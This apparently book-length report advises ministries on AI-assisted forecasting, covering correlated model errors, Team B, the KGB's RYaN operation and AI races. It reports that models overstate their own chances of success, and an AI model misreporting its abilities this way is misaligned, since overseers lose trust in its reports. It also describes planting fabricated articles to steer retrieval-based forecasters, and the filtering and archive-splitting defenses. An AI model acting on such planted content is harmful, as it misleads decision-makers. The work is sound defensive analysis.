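Adversaries have long planted false information for people to find. In 1943 British intelligence left a corpse with forged invasion papers off the coast of Spain, and the contents of the papers reached Berlin. Planting a false article for a forecasting system to find is much easier.

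Zhang and Stadie included one fabricated article that contradicted a model's forecast among the documents the model read. The forecast changed to match the article 82% of the time on questions about stocks and 74% on questions from prediction markets. A genuine article in its place changed only about a fifth of forecasts. Only 4–6% of the models' written reasons included any doubt that the invented event had happened.

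Searching widely usually makes a forecaster better, but also more likely to find the fabricated article. The rebuilt versions of Bridgewater's and xAI's systems found it in about 90% of runs on stock questions, compared with 17% for a simpler system that searched once. On political questions where the archive contained the article, 63% and 74% of their forecasts that had opposed it switched to its side. The archives held only a few thousand passages each, so one article was easier to find than it would be on the open web.

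A second experiment suggests that a large archive alone gives limited protection. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used an archive of 17.4 million articles, and their system still retrieved 84% of the articles they planted. Five fabricated articles about the cryptocurrency company Tether raised the forecast probability that it would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%, but it did not become insolvent. Planted articles moved the forecast by about 21 points whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure website. The models were small, however, and their forecasts were weak even before any articles were planted.

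A human analyst would ask who published the story, but these models did not use the publisher's name even though it was in their input. Limiting the system to well-known publishers worked only when the publisher labels were genuine, so an office has to verify where an article came from before giving it to the model.

Asking a model whether an article is fake doesn't solve the problem. The models that Zhang and Stadie tested flagged 98% of the fabrications, but also 46% of the genuine articles. If one article in a hundred is fake, only about 2% of the flagged articles will be fake. The models can't look up events that happened after their training, so they have little basis for telling real news from invented news. In the rebuilt Bridgewater system, the supervisor identified thin sourcing in 29% of the attacked runs, but its rules rarely let it act on this.

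The attack may not be apparent from a forecast log. The planted articles in these tests sometimes pointed toward the true outcome and sometimes away from it, so average accuracy hardly changed even though the attacker was steering the forecasts. Zhang and Stadie found that it helped to combine two defenses, filtering out suspicious passages and taking the median forecast from separate runs that each read a different part of the archive. A determined attacker could still get past both, and together they discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack. Splitting the archive also requires control of it, which an intelligence agency may have but a system searching the open web does not.

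Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites with few human readers. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August found a much smaller effect. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They concluded that chatbots draw on such sites mainly when reliable sources are scarce, and saw little sign of successful manipulation.

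The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard asked about claims the network was already spreading, so its figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Newer models may also behave differently. But the second explanation offers a minister little reassurance, because reliable sources are scarcest on the subjects a government most needs warning about, such as a remote border district or an obscure general.

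### What professional standards leave out

The directive that sets the official US scale of probability words also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. It was written with human analysts in mind. Existing standards don't settle how to validate a machine's judgment, how to audit a machine's influence on a report, or how to keep analysts' skills from declining.

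Some in the profession want every report to mark which parts came from AI and to include the prompts that produced them. They also want a review whenever an AI-derived judgment leads to a mistake. Marking would help a superior decide which passages to question a person about and which to test by changing the evidence given to the AI. Marking becomes difficult when an analyst has used AI to frame the problem and choose the explanations, because the AI's influence is then spread through text that the analyst wrote.

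AI drafting may also reduce the back-and-forth in which senior analysts teach junior ones to build and defend an argument. An office could keep some of that exchange by having junior analysts run the evidence checks themselves and explain the results to a superior who can interrupt.

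## Getting an independent second opinion

Someone who doubts a forecast can examine the reasons behind it or ask for another forecast. A second opinion helps most when the two estimators make different mistakes. Suppose the true chance that a neighboring country mobilizes is 60%. If one adviser says 80% and another says 50%, their average of 65% is closer to the truth than either estimate. If they say 80% and 90%, their average of 85% is further from the truth than the first adviser's estimate.

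Forecasters have correlated errors when they tend to be too high on the same questions and too low on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Take *n* equally good forecasters with no constant lean, each with an average squared error (or variance) of *s*², and a correlation of *r* between any two. The error variance of their average forecast is

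*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The formula follows from splitting each error into a shared part and an individual part, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does in its model of AI errors. The shared part makes up a fraction *r* of the variance, and averaging does not reduce it. The individual parts partly cancel out, so their contribution falls from 1 − *r* to (1 − *r*)/*n* of the original variance.

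| Forecasters averaged | Variance left if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.2 | If *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 80% |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.8, they provide about as much as 1.2, and asking ninety more people adds almost nothing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this way of counting to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging does not reduce it. If ten forecasters all overstate the chance of war by 10 points, their average overstates it by 10 points too.

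### Team B

In 1976 the US government commissioned a second opinion on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. Official estimates in the 1960s had forecast too few Soviet intercontinental missiles, partly because analysts assumed that Moscow would not try to match the American total. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the analysts were still too complacent, and in August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

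Three outside panels, together called Team B, received the same secret data as the official analysts. Two worked on technical questions, and the third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, worked on Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present. Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders might well expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

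The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff, compares Team B's claims with what happened.

| Team B's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile defense system | It never did |
| It might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
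| Its military build-up was accelerating, and the civilian economy would not hold it back | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

When US intelligence had no sign that the Soviet Union was developing ways to detect submarines other than by sound, Team B took even that as a reason for concern. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had helped negotiate the arms control agreements that Team B's supporters disliked, but his politics don't affect the bomber count. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, is more sympathetic. It argues that some faults Team B identified, such as viewing each Soviet weapons program in isolation, still harm US assessments. Team B may have been right about some of those faults, but its own forecasts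 were poor.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of outside review without judging who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the technical panels had contributed constructively, with real give-and-take on both sides, but that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the result. The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked a one-sided version to the press. The committee wanted future panels to represent a broad range of views.

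A panel chosen for its opinion tells a decision-maker little, because it would probably reach the same conclusion whatever the data showed. Team B's errors also didn't offset those of the official analysts, even though the two groups disagreed fiercely. According to the CIA history, official estimates in this period generally overstated the Soviet threat. Team B overstated it even more, so averaging the two would have been less accurate than using the official estimates alone.

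### Red teams and crowds

A red team is a smaller and quicker check. Its members can play the adversary or attack a conclusion that other analysts have reached. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, US officials asked analysts who had not worked on the case to review the evidence. The reviewers' lowest estimate was about a 40% chance that bin Laden was there, while some officials who had worked on the case put it as high as 95%. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome can't show which estimate was better founded. Because the reviewers read the same reports as the original team, they could catch a weak inference but would have had trouble catching a false report.

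Averaging works better when many people with different knowledge answer the same question. Metaculus takes a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, and this median has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

Even separate research teams can make many of the same errors. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined many teams' forecasts of COVID-19 cases. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, while the typical model had 13% less. It estimates that unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have achieved a 97% reduction. That seems too high, because the average absolute error of such a combination falls with the square root of the number of models, which would give a reduction of about 84% for 28 models. Under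 the formula for the variance of an average, the actual 34% implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, so the 28 models would have been worth fewer than two independent ones.

### Ten runs of one model are not ten analysts

A minister's staff can get ten forecasts from one AI system within minutes, and averaging them reduces the random variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search and improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the opposite outcome fell much more, by 76% on a squared measure.

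Averaging ten runs removes 90% of the random part of the squared error. Since that lowered the score by about 0.010, the whole random part must be about 0.011, and even a million runs would bring the score only to about 0.141. Some of the remaining error is bad luck that no forecaster could avoid, and the rest comes from mistakes the model makes every time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people, although repeated estimates help more when the person reconsiders from a different premise. The paper also cites an experiment in which taking the median of 30 runs greatly improved weak language models' rough numerical estimates but did not improve the strongest models' estimates.

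### Different companies, similar mistakes

A second system from another company may be less independent than the staff expect. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, use similar designs and reward similar kinds of answers. One planted article can mislead both systems if they search the web, and if they copy the same market price, their agreement adds no information beyond that price.

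Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, giving them only each question and its background. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1–0.3 Spiro gives for people. Spiro likens the three models to a single forecaster whose answers vary randomly.

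The comparison probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. If two forecasters independently gave random numbers, typically within 10 points of 50%, for a series of coin tosses, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.96. The correlation of 0.77 means that averaging these models would improve their Brier score only a little, but some of that limit comes from luck. All three models also gave too much probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared mistake.

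Questions with known answers avoid the problem of luck. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. They did so more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base design, or were individually more accurate. The last result suggests that it is harder to find two systems that are both highly accurate and independent, though better models may choose the same wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth.

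In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The tests did not involve forecasting, so the exact figures won't carry over to questions about war. They still show that a unanimous panel of models can be wrong far more often than its size suggests.

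### Mixing models and letting them deliberate

Human forecasters often improve when they discuss their reasons. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether AI models do too, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 202 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. In groups of three, the models forecast each question separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. Each group had either one of each model or three copies of the same model, and its members received either the same background information or different parts of it.

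The table gives each group's log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
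| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

When different models with the same information discussed their forecasts, the probability they typically gave the actual outcome rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. The gain is small, and Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance is a more plausible explanation than the p-value of 0.017 suggests. Discussion among copies of the same model produced no gain. The background information did not improve the models' first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling what each knows.

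Discussion can also make forecasts worse. In research that Spiro cites, people who saw one another's predictions made more similar ones, and were sometimes less accurate as a group. An office that lets models deliberate should therefore keep their first-round forecasts, because agreement reached after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who worked separately.

Averaging forecasts from different models may bring much of the benefit of an independent second opinion. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations on 113 questions from one tournament and found that the best ones combined forecasters that were accurate and weakly correlated with each other. The developer of the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest included xAI's Grok because it had a low correlation with the other models.

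Variety doesn't make up for poor accuracy. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 contest, the ten best bots together nearly matched the professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 points per question against the professionals. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, that score would correspond to the team giving it about 62%. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, leveling off at around 50 bots. More than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own bots, which shared one prompt. Many of the bots added to larger teams were therefore probably prone to similar errors as well as less accurate.

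### When every analyst asks the same model

Analysts often have information a machine lacks, and make different mistakes, so they can give a good second opinion. That opinion is less useful if they see the machine's forecast before making their own.

Suppose ten analysts and a machine are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.2. If the analysts work alone, the average of their estimates has 28% of one analyst's error variance. Including the machine as an eleventh forecaster lowers this to 27%. Now suppose each analyst instead consults the machine and moves halfway to its answer. Each analyst's error variance falls to 60% of its original level, but the error variance of their average rises from 28% to 42% of that level. The average gets worse because the machine's error is now part of every estimate, which raises the correlation between the analysts' errors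 from 0.2 to 0.67. A decision-maker who sees ten similar figures may take them for strong confirmation.

A much more accurate machine would change the result. If its typical error were half an analyst's, and the analysts moved halfway toward its estimate, the variance of the group's average would fall to 18%. But the office could get the same benefit by recording the analysts' and the machine's estimates separately and combining them afterward. With the analysts' own views on record, it could also change the weights later.

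Institutions can lose independence in the same way. If the foreign ministry, the army staff and an allied government all report a probability of 80% after consulting the same model, the minister has heard little more than one opinion. The minister's staff should ask each of them which model it used and what its analysts thought before consulting it.

Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus users had begun to share AI models' errors after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions, the crowd moved slightly toward the forecasts that later models gave, but this could be because its forecasts were becoming more accurate in general. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and these users were unusually skilled, so the result is little guide to what happens in a busy ministry. Spiro also found that people's biases before ChatGPT resembled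 the models' across five subjects, which is a very small sample. The models may have learned some of these biases from human writing. If so, even analysts who never use AI would share some of its mistakes.

The forecast log already has a place for the estimate an analyst makes before seeing the AI's. An office can collect two or three of these estimates, each with its main reason, from analysts who have not conferred. On the most important subjects, at least one analyst could work without the AI throughout.

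### Choosing the second estimator from the log

A forecast log lets an office measure how much a second estimator would add:

1. Select resolved questions that the current system and every candidate answered at about the same time, without seeing one another's forecasts.
2. Subtract the outcome from each forecast. A forecast of 80% has an error of −0.2 if the event happened and +0.8 if it did not.
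3. Use a spreadsheet's correlation function on the current system's errors and each candidate's. Record each estimator's average error too, because this reveals a lean toward "yes" or "no".
4. For each candidate, average its forecast with the current system's on every question, and calculate the Brier score of those averages.
5. Choose the candidate with the best score in step 4, then confirm the result on new questions.

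If neither estimator has an overall lean, the score in step 4 is

(*B*₁ + *B*₂ + 2*r*√(*B*₁*B*₂))/4,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are their separate Brier scores. The table gives invented results for a system that scores 0.120 alone.

| Candidate | Candidate's own Brier score | Correlation with current system | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 0.120 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
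| Another company's model | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.115 |
| Desk analysts | 0.135 | 0.75 | **0.111** |
| An older, weaker model | 0.180 | 0.75 | 0.130 |

The desk analysts are less accurate than the other company's model but make the better second opinion. The older model differs from the current system as much as the analysts do, but its errors are so large that including it makes the combined forecast worse. When two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an equal average beats the better forecaster alone only if the other's typical error is less than about 11% larger. That limit rises to about 54% when the correlation is 0.2.

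Luck raises all these correlations, as it did in Spiro's study, so they are more useful for ranking candidates than for counting shared mistakes. They are also uncertain, since a correlation of 0.75 measured on 100 independent questions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.82. The range is wider if some of the questions are about the same crisis, because related questions provide less information than independent ones.

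An office that has few resolved questions can start by measuring how much the forecasters disagree. The Brier score of two forecasters' average forecast equals the average of their separate scores minus a quarter of their mean squared difference. For forecasts of 80% and 60%, averaging lowers the score by 0.01, which is an improvement, whether or not the event happens. The office can calculate this before it knows any outcomes, but it can't tell from the result whether a candidate for the second opinion disagrees because it knows more or because it is bad at forecasting.

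Staff should also count the questions on which both estimators gave at least 80% to something that didn't happen, or at most 20% to something that did. A moderate correlation across hundreds of routine questions can hide a few serious errors about wars that both made. If two candidates for second estimator are too close to separate, the one that relies on different sources from the first estimator is safer, because one false report is less likely to mislead both estimators.

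## Judging assessments of capability

A second opinion is most useful when nobody can check the answer directly, but analysts can sometimes check a claim about capability. If an analyst thinks a neighboring country's new missile can fly 800 kilometers, one tracked flight of that length would confirm it. No observation in January could similarly establish whether that country will mobilize by March.

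More often, the evidence only sets limits on what a system might be able to do. Suppose a missile misses its target in all 20 known tests. If the tests are independent, a missile with a true hit rate of 14% would still miss 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so assessors can't safely rule out a rate that high. Ten missiles with that hit rate, fired together, would have a 78% chance of at least one hit. An assessment that the missile "doesn't work" would leave out that possibility. A more useful assessment lists what observers have seen the missile do, what they have seen it fail to do and in what conditions, and what no one has yet seen tried.

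Capability also sets an upper limit on a forecast of intention, but no lower limit. If there is a 30% chance that the neighbor is able to mobilize by March, the chance that it will do so can't exceed 30%. If it is certainly able to mobilize, the chance that it will could still be anything from 0 to 100%. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a computer in assessments that failed to keep capability and intention separate.

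### The KGB's scale of relative strength

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, built a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model contained about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force and currency reserves.

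The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from a US first strike |
| 45 | The model's reported result in 1984 |
| 40 | Warning level: below this, the KGB and military leaders would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security |

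According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the model, or that anyone had connected it to military plans. The board was also unsure how much the monthly results influenced Soviet leaders, though it suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers.

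The scale rested on the premise that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to launch a surprise attack. A drop from 60 to 45 could therefore come from a stagnant Soviet economy and better American electronics, without any change in American intentions. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, understood the difference between capability and intention. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote a private conversation from 1981 in which he said that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war." He thought Washington wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, and added that he might be wrong.

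### The hunt for warning signs

In May 1981 Andropov announced an intelligence operation to detect preparations for a nuclear strike, which became known as RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, suggests that it was partly a response to secret American probes near Soviet borders. US bombers flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute, and in 1981 a fleet of 83 allied ships entered northern waters without Soviet forces detecting it. The probes were meant to keep Moscow uncertain. They demonstrated a real capability for surprise, but Soviet officers had to infer the intention behind them.

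The KGB sent its stations in NATO countries more urgent orders in February 1983. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the KGB calculated that they could reach targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes. The London station had to report every two weeks, even when it had found nothing.

In the Able Archer exercise that November, NATO tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated moving its forces through every stage of alert. The KGB asked its stations about a supposed alert at US bases. Some Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons out of storage. The exercise ended on November 11, and the Soviet alert apparently ended at the same time.

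KGB officers abroad kept reporting alarming information because they were required to, even when they doubted it. The board found that none of the London officers who concentrated on the task believed an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Yet in March 1984 the London station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", that was based on a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise. It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on Moscow's list of warning signs, and headquarters praised this report in particular. The cables didn't name specific sources, so readers in Moscow couldn't easily tell newspaper stories from secret intelligence.

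By November 1984 the KGB had a catalog of 292 signs, covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy. Some concerned the White House parking lot and the handling of important documents at the US National Archives. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, later reported that it could cover 226 of them, "though to varying degree."

Interest faded as no attack came. When the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague replied with a "strong Russian expletive". But Schaefer and colleagues found monthly reports from as late as April 1989, including one from 1987 whose title referred to signs of a sudden nuclear attack but which recorded plans to eliminate nuclear missiles.

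### Markus Wolf's doubts

Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called the operation "a burdensome waste of time" in a 1997 memoir that Fischer quotes. He had nevertheless carried out his orders, setting up a round-the-clock situation center with a special link to Moscow. The memoir is weak evidence of what he thought in 1984, because by the time it was published everyone knew that no attack had come.

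The record from the time is less flattering. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Wolf (1984) reported that one of his generals had told the KGB that the service fully agreed with its approach. The most probing doubts in the note came from the KGB's own visitor, Major General Lev Shapkin. He warned against being deceived by a large number of Western measures. He pointed out that about a third of the adversary's nuclear forces were always ready, so a decision to attack might not produce many of the signs on the list. He wanted the list to include only steps an attacker would have to take.

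Shapkin also warned that computer projects might never work unless their designers solved some basic problems. One of the commentaries by Schaefer and colleagues credits this warning to Wolf, but Wolf's note attributes it to Shapkin. The operation had skeptics at several levels, in London, East Berlin and Moscow, but they kept supplying it.

### What historians dispute

The advisory board concluded in 1990 that at least some Soviet leaders had really feared an attack. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never considered Able Archer a cover for an attack and never thought of striking first. Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and others have also challenged the story of a near-disaster, while Nate Jones, Taylor Downing and others defend it. Miles observes that the historians who use Eastern European archives most are the most skeptical. He adds that evidence of American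 officials' belief in a Soviet war scare doesn't show what Soviet officials believed.

His most important claim is that RYaN was little more than a research project in November 1983. The East German files support him. The Stasi's report *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) is dated November 7, the day Able Archer's main phase began. According to the archive's summary, the head of KGB foreign intelligence had told East German officials that no central decisions about RYaN had yet been made. The KGB did not set up a division to evaluate the signs until July 1984, and by that August it had set aside 300 posts for RYaN work.

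This is strong evidence against the idea that a finished warning system brought the Politburo close to war, but weaker evidence that the week was safe. US intelligence released in 2021 suggests that the commander of a Soviet air army in Poland ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and most KGB files remain closed. Because the evaluation division started late, stations also sent Moscow alarming reports for more than a year before it had staff assigned to interpret them.

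### The checks that were missing

The KGB could have checked its scale against history. Until 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union. One case can't prove that a weaker country is safe, but it is evidence against treating a low score as a sign that war is near. The published record contains no sign that anyone made this comparison.

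The signs had a similar problem. Schaefer and colleagues found no ranking or numerical weights for them, no known number of signs that would amount to a warning, and only a passing reference to false alarms. If each of the 226 signs that the Stasi could cover appeared on 5% of ordinary days, about 11 would be present on a typical day when nobody was planning anything. During a large exercise there might be dozens, because the exercise moves troops, changes radio traffic and keeps officials at work late.

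To interpret a sign, an analyst needs to know how often it appears in peacetime. A blood drive is about as likely in an ordinary week as in the week before an attack, so it should not change the estimated chance of an attack. Even an unusual cluster of signs may leave an attack unlikely. If the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 10,000, and the cluster is 100 times as likely before an attack as at other times, seeing it raises the chance to only about 1%. That may justify further investigation, but it would hardly justify a preemptive strike.

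Shapkin saw that steps an attacker can't avoid are more informative, because their absence is evidence against an attack. Both services had agents inside NATO headquarters who could look for such steps. One of them, Rainer Rupp, later said that his handlers asked him during Able Archer whether NATO was preparing to strike, and that he told them he saw no preparations. Historians can confirm only part of his story.

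After the meeting with Shapkin, Wolf's East German service resolved to revise its own catalog "in strict congruity" with the KGB's. The two services would then tend to raise the same false alarms, so the East Germans did not provide an independent second opinion either.

### When an AI system is the thing assessed

A ministry that considers giving work to an AI system needs an assessment of what the system can do, for example whether it can find the faults in a power station's control software. The quickest way to find out is to ask the system, which will usually answer. Researchers have compared such answers with how the systems performed.

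In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. When failure carried a penalty, the models chose which tasks to accept in a roughly sensible way given their own estimates, but the choices turned out badly because the estimates were too high.

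Jean Kaddour and colleagues asked AI agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task, and found larger errors (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted they would succeed 77% of the time. An agent with that success rate that gave 77% for every task would have a Brier score of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 it could get by always saying 50%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always clear. Agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work.

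Suppose the ministry gains one unit when the system succeeds and loses three when it fails. Using the system is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. A self-reported success rate of 77% is above this threshold, but if the system's true rate is 22%, the ministry loses about two units per task on average.

A test would have prevented this. If the ministry tries the system on 50 representative tasks and it completes 11, the true success rate is probably between 13% and 35%. That range is wide, but it rules out 77%. The test also covers the whole product, including its tools and settings, which the model may know little about. A model's description of its own abilities can sound sincere but contain little information about the product. It draws on training text that is mostly about earlier systems, and the developers may have trained the model to describe itself in a certain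 way.

People who use a system can misjudge it too. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The programmers' misjudgment is the more lasting lesson, because they were judging work they had just done.

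Staff can still use the system's own estimates to decide which tasks to test first, since most models can tell easier tasks from harder ones to some degree. They can also correct the estimates as they would correct a forecaster's, by comparing past predictions with results. Test results can understate what a model can do, so a success is stronger evidence of its ability than a failure is of its inability.

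### What a rival's AI can do

A government can often buy access to a rival's AI model and test it directly, which it can't do with a rival's missile. Its staff can run their own tasks, preferably ones that have never been public. The results give only a lower limit on the rival's capability, because the rival may have a stronger system that it hasn't released, or better tools for using the same one. An honest assessment would therefore separate what the public model did in tests from what analysts infer about unreleased ones, and give a range for what they infer.

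More information about a rival does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows this with a mathematical model of a race to build a powerful AI system. In a simple version, two sides each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each side chooses a level of safety, also between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a side down, so the side with the higher capability minus safety wins. Each side considers a victory by the other as bad as a disaster.

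If both sides' capabilities are known and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without letting the other side win. If the leader chose 0.3, the other side could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 minus the capability gap, or 90%.

If neither side knows its own capability or the other's, each has to weigh a safer victory against a lower chance of winning. Suppose both start at the same safety level, *s*, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one side raises its safety level by 0.01, a victory is worth 0.01 more, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. Its chance of winning also falls by about 0.01, which subtracts about 0.01 × *s*. The two effects balance when *s* is 0.5, so the risk is 50%.

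| Gap between the two sides | Risk if neither capability is known | Risk if both are known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| Average over all possible gaps | 50% | 67% |

Information lowers the risk when it reveals a large gap and raises it when it reveals a close race. Close races are more common in this version, so information raises the risk on average. Unlike these players, real governments can negotiate, may prefer a rival's safe system to a disaster, and usually know something about their own capability. The numbers are therefore an illustration, but the mechanism is plausible.

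A false assessment can be worse than either. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.8 but its analysts report a gap of 0.1. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.1 and takes a 90% risk when it could have won with a 20% risk. In this model, an intelligence service that exaggerates a rival's progress as a precaution would increase the danger it was trying to avoid.

### When a rival will have it

In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could have one in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one that August. Giving both a likely date and an earliest date is good practice, but even the earliest date was too late. Soviet spies had obtained American designs, so the project could skip steps that analysts might have expected it to take.

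Most projects err in the other direction, taking longer or costing more than planned. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. A 2002 study by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that almost nine in ten of 258 large transport projects cost more than planned. Across all 258, costs averaged 28% above plan.

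A common remedy is to start from past projects of the same kind. Suppose the neighbor announces that a new missile will be ready in 24 months. Of ten comparable projects, two finished on schedule, and the typical one took one and a half times as long as planned. The central estimate becomes 36 months, with about a 20% chance that the missile will be ready in 24. A minister who has to build defenses may care more about that 20% chance than about the central estimate. Past records are good evidence that insiders' plans are too optimistic, but deciding which projects are comparable takes judgment.

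Another remedy is an independent cost estimate. The Pentagon has an office that prepares or reviews such estimates for major weapons programs, separately from the officials who run them. This removes one motive for optimism, since the office has no program to lose if the figure is high. It is harder to tell whether independent estimates improve accuracy, because programs don't receive them at random. Officials also often change a program after seeing the estimate, so the final cost can't be compared directly with the original figure.

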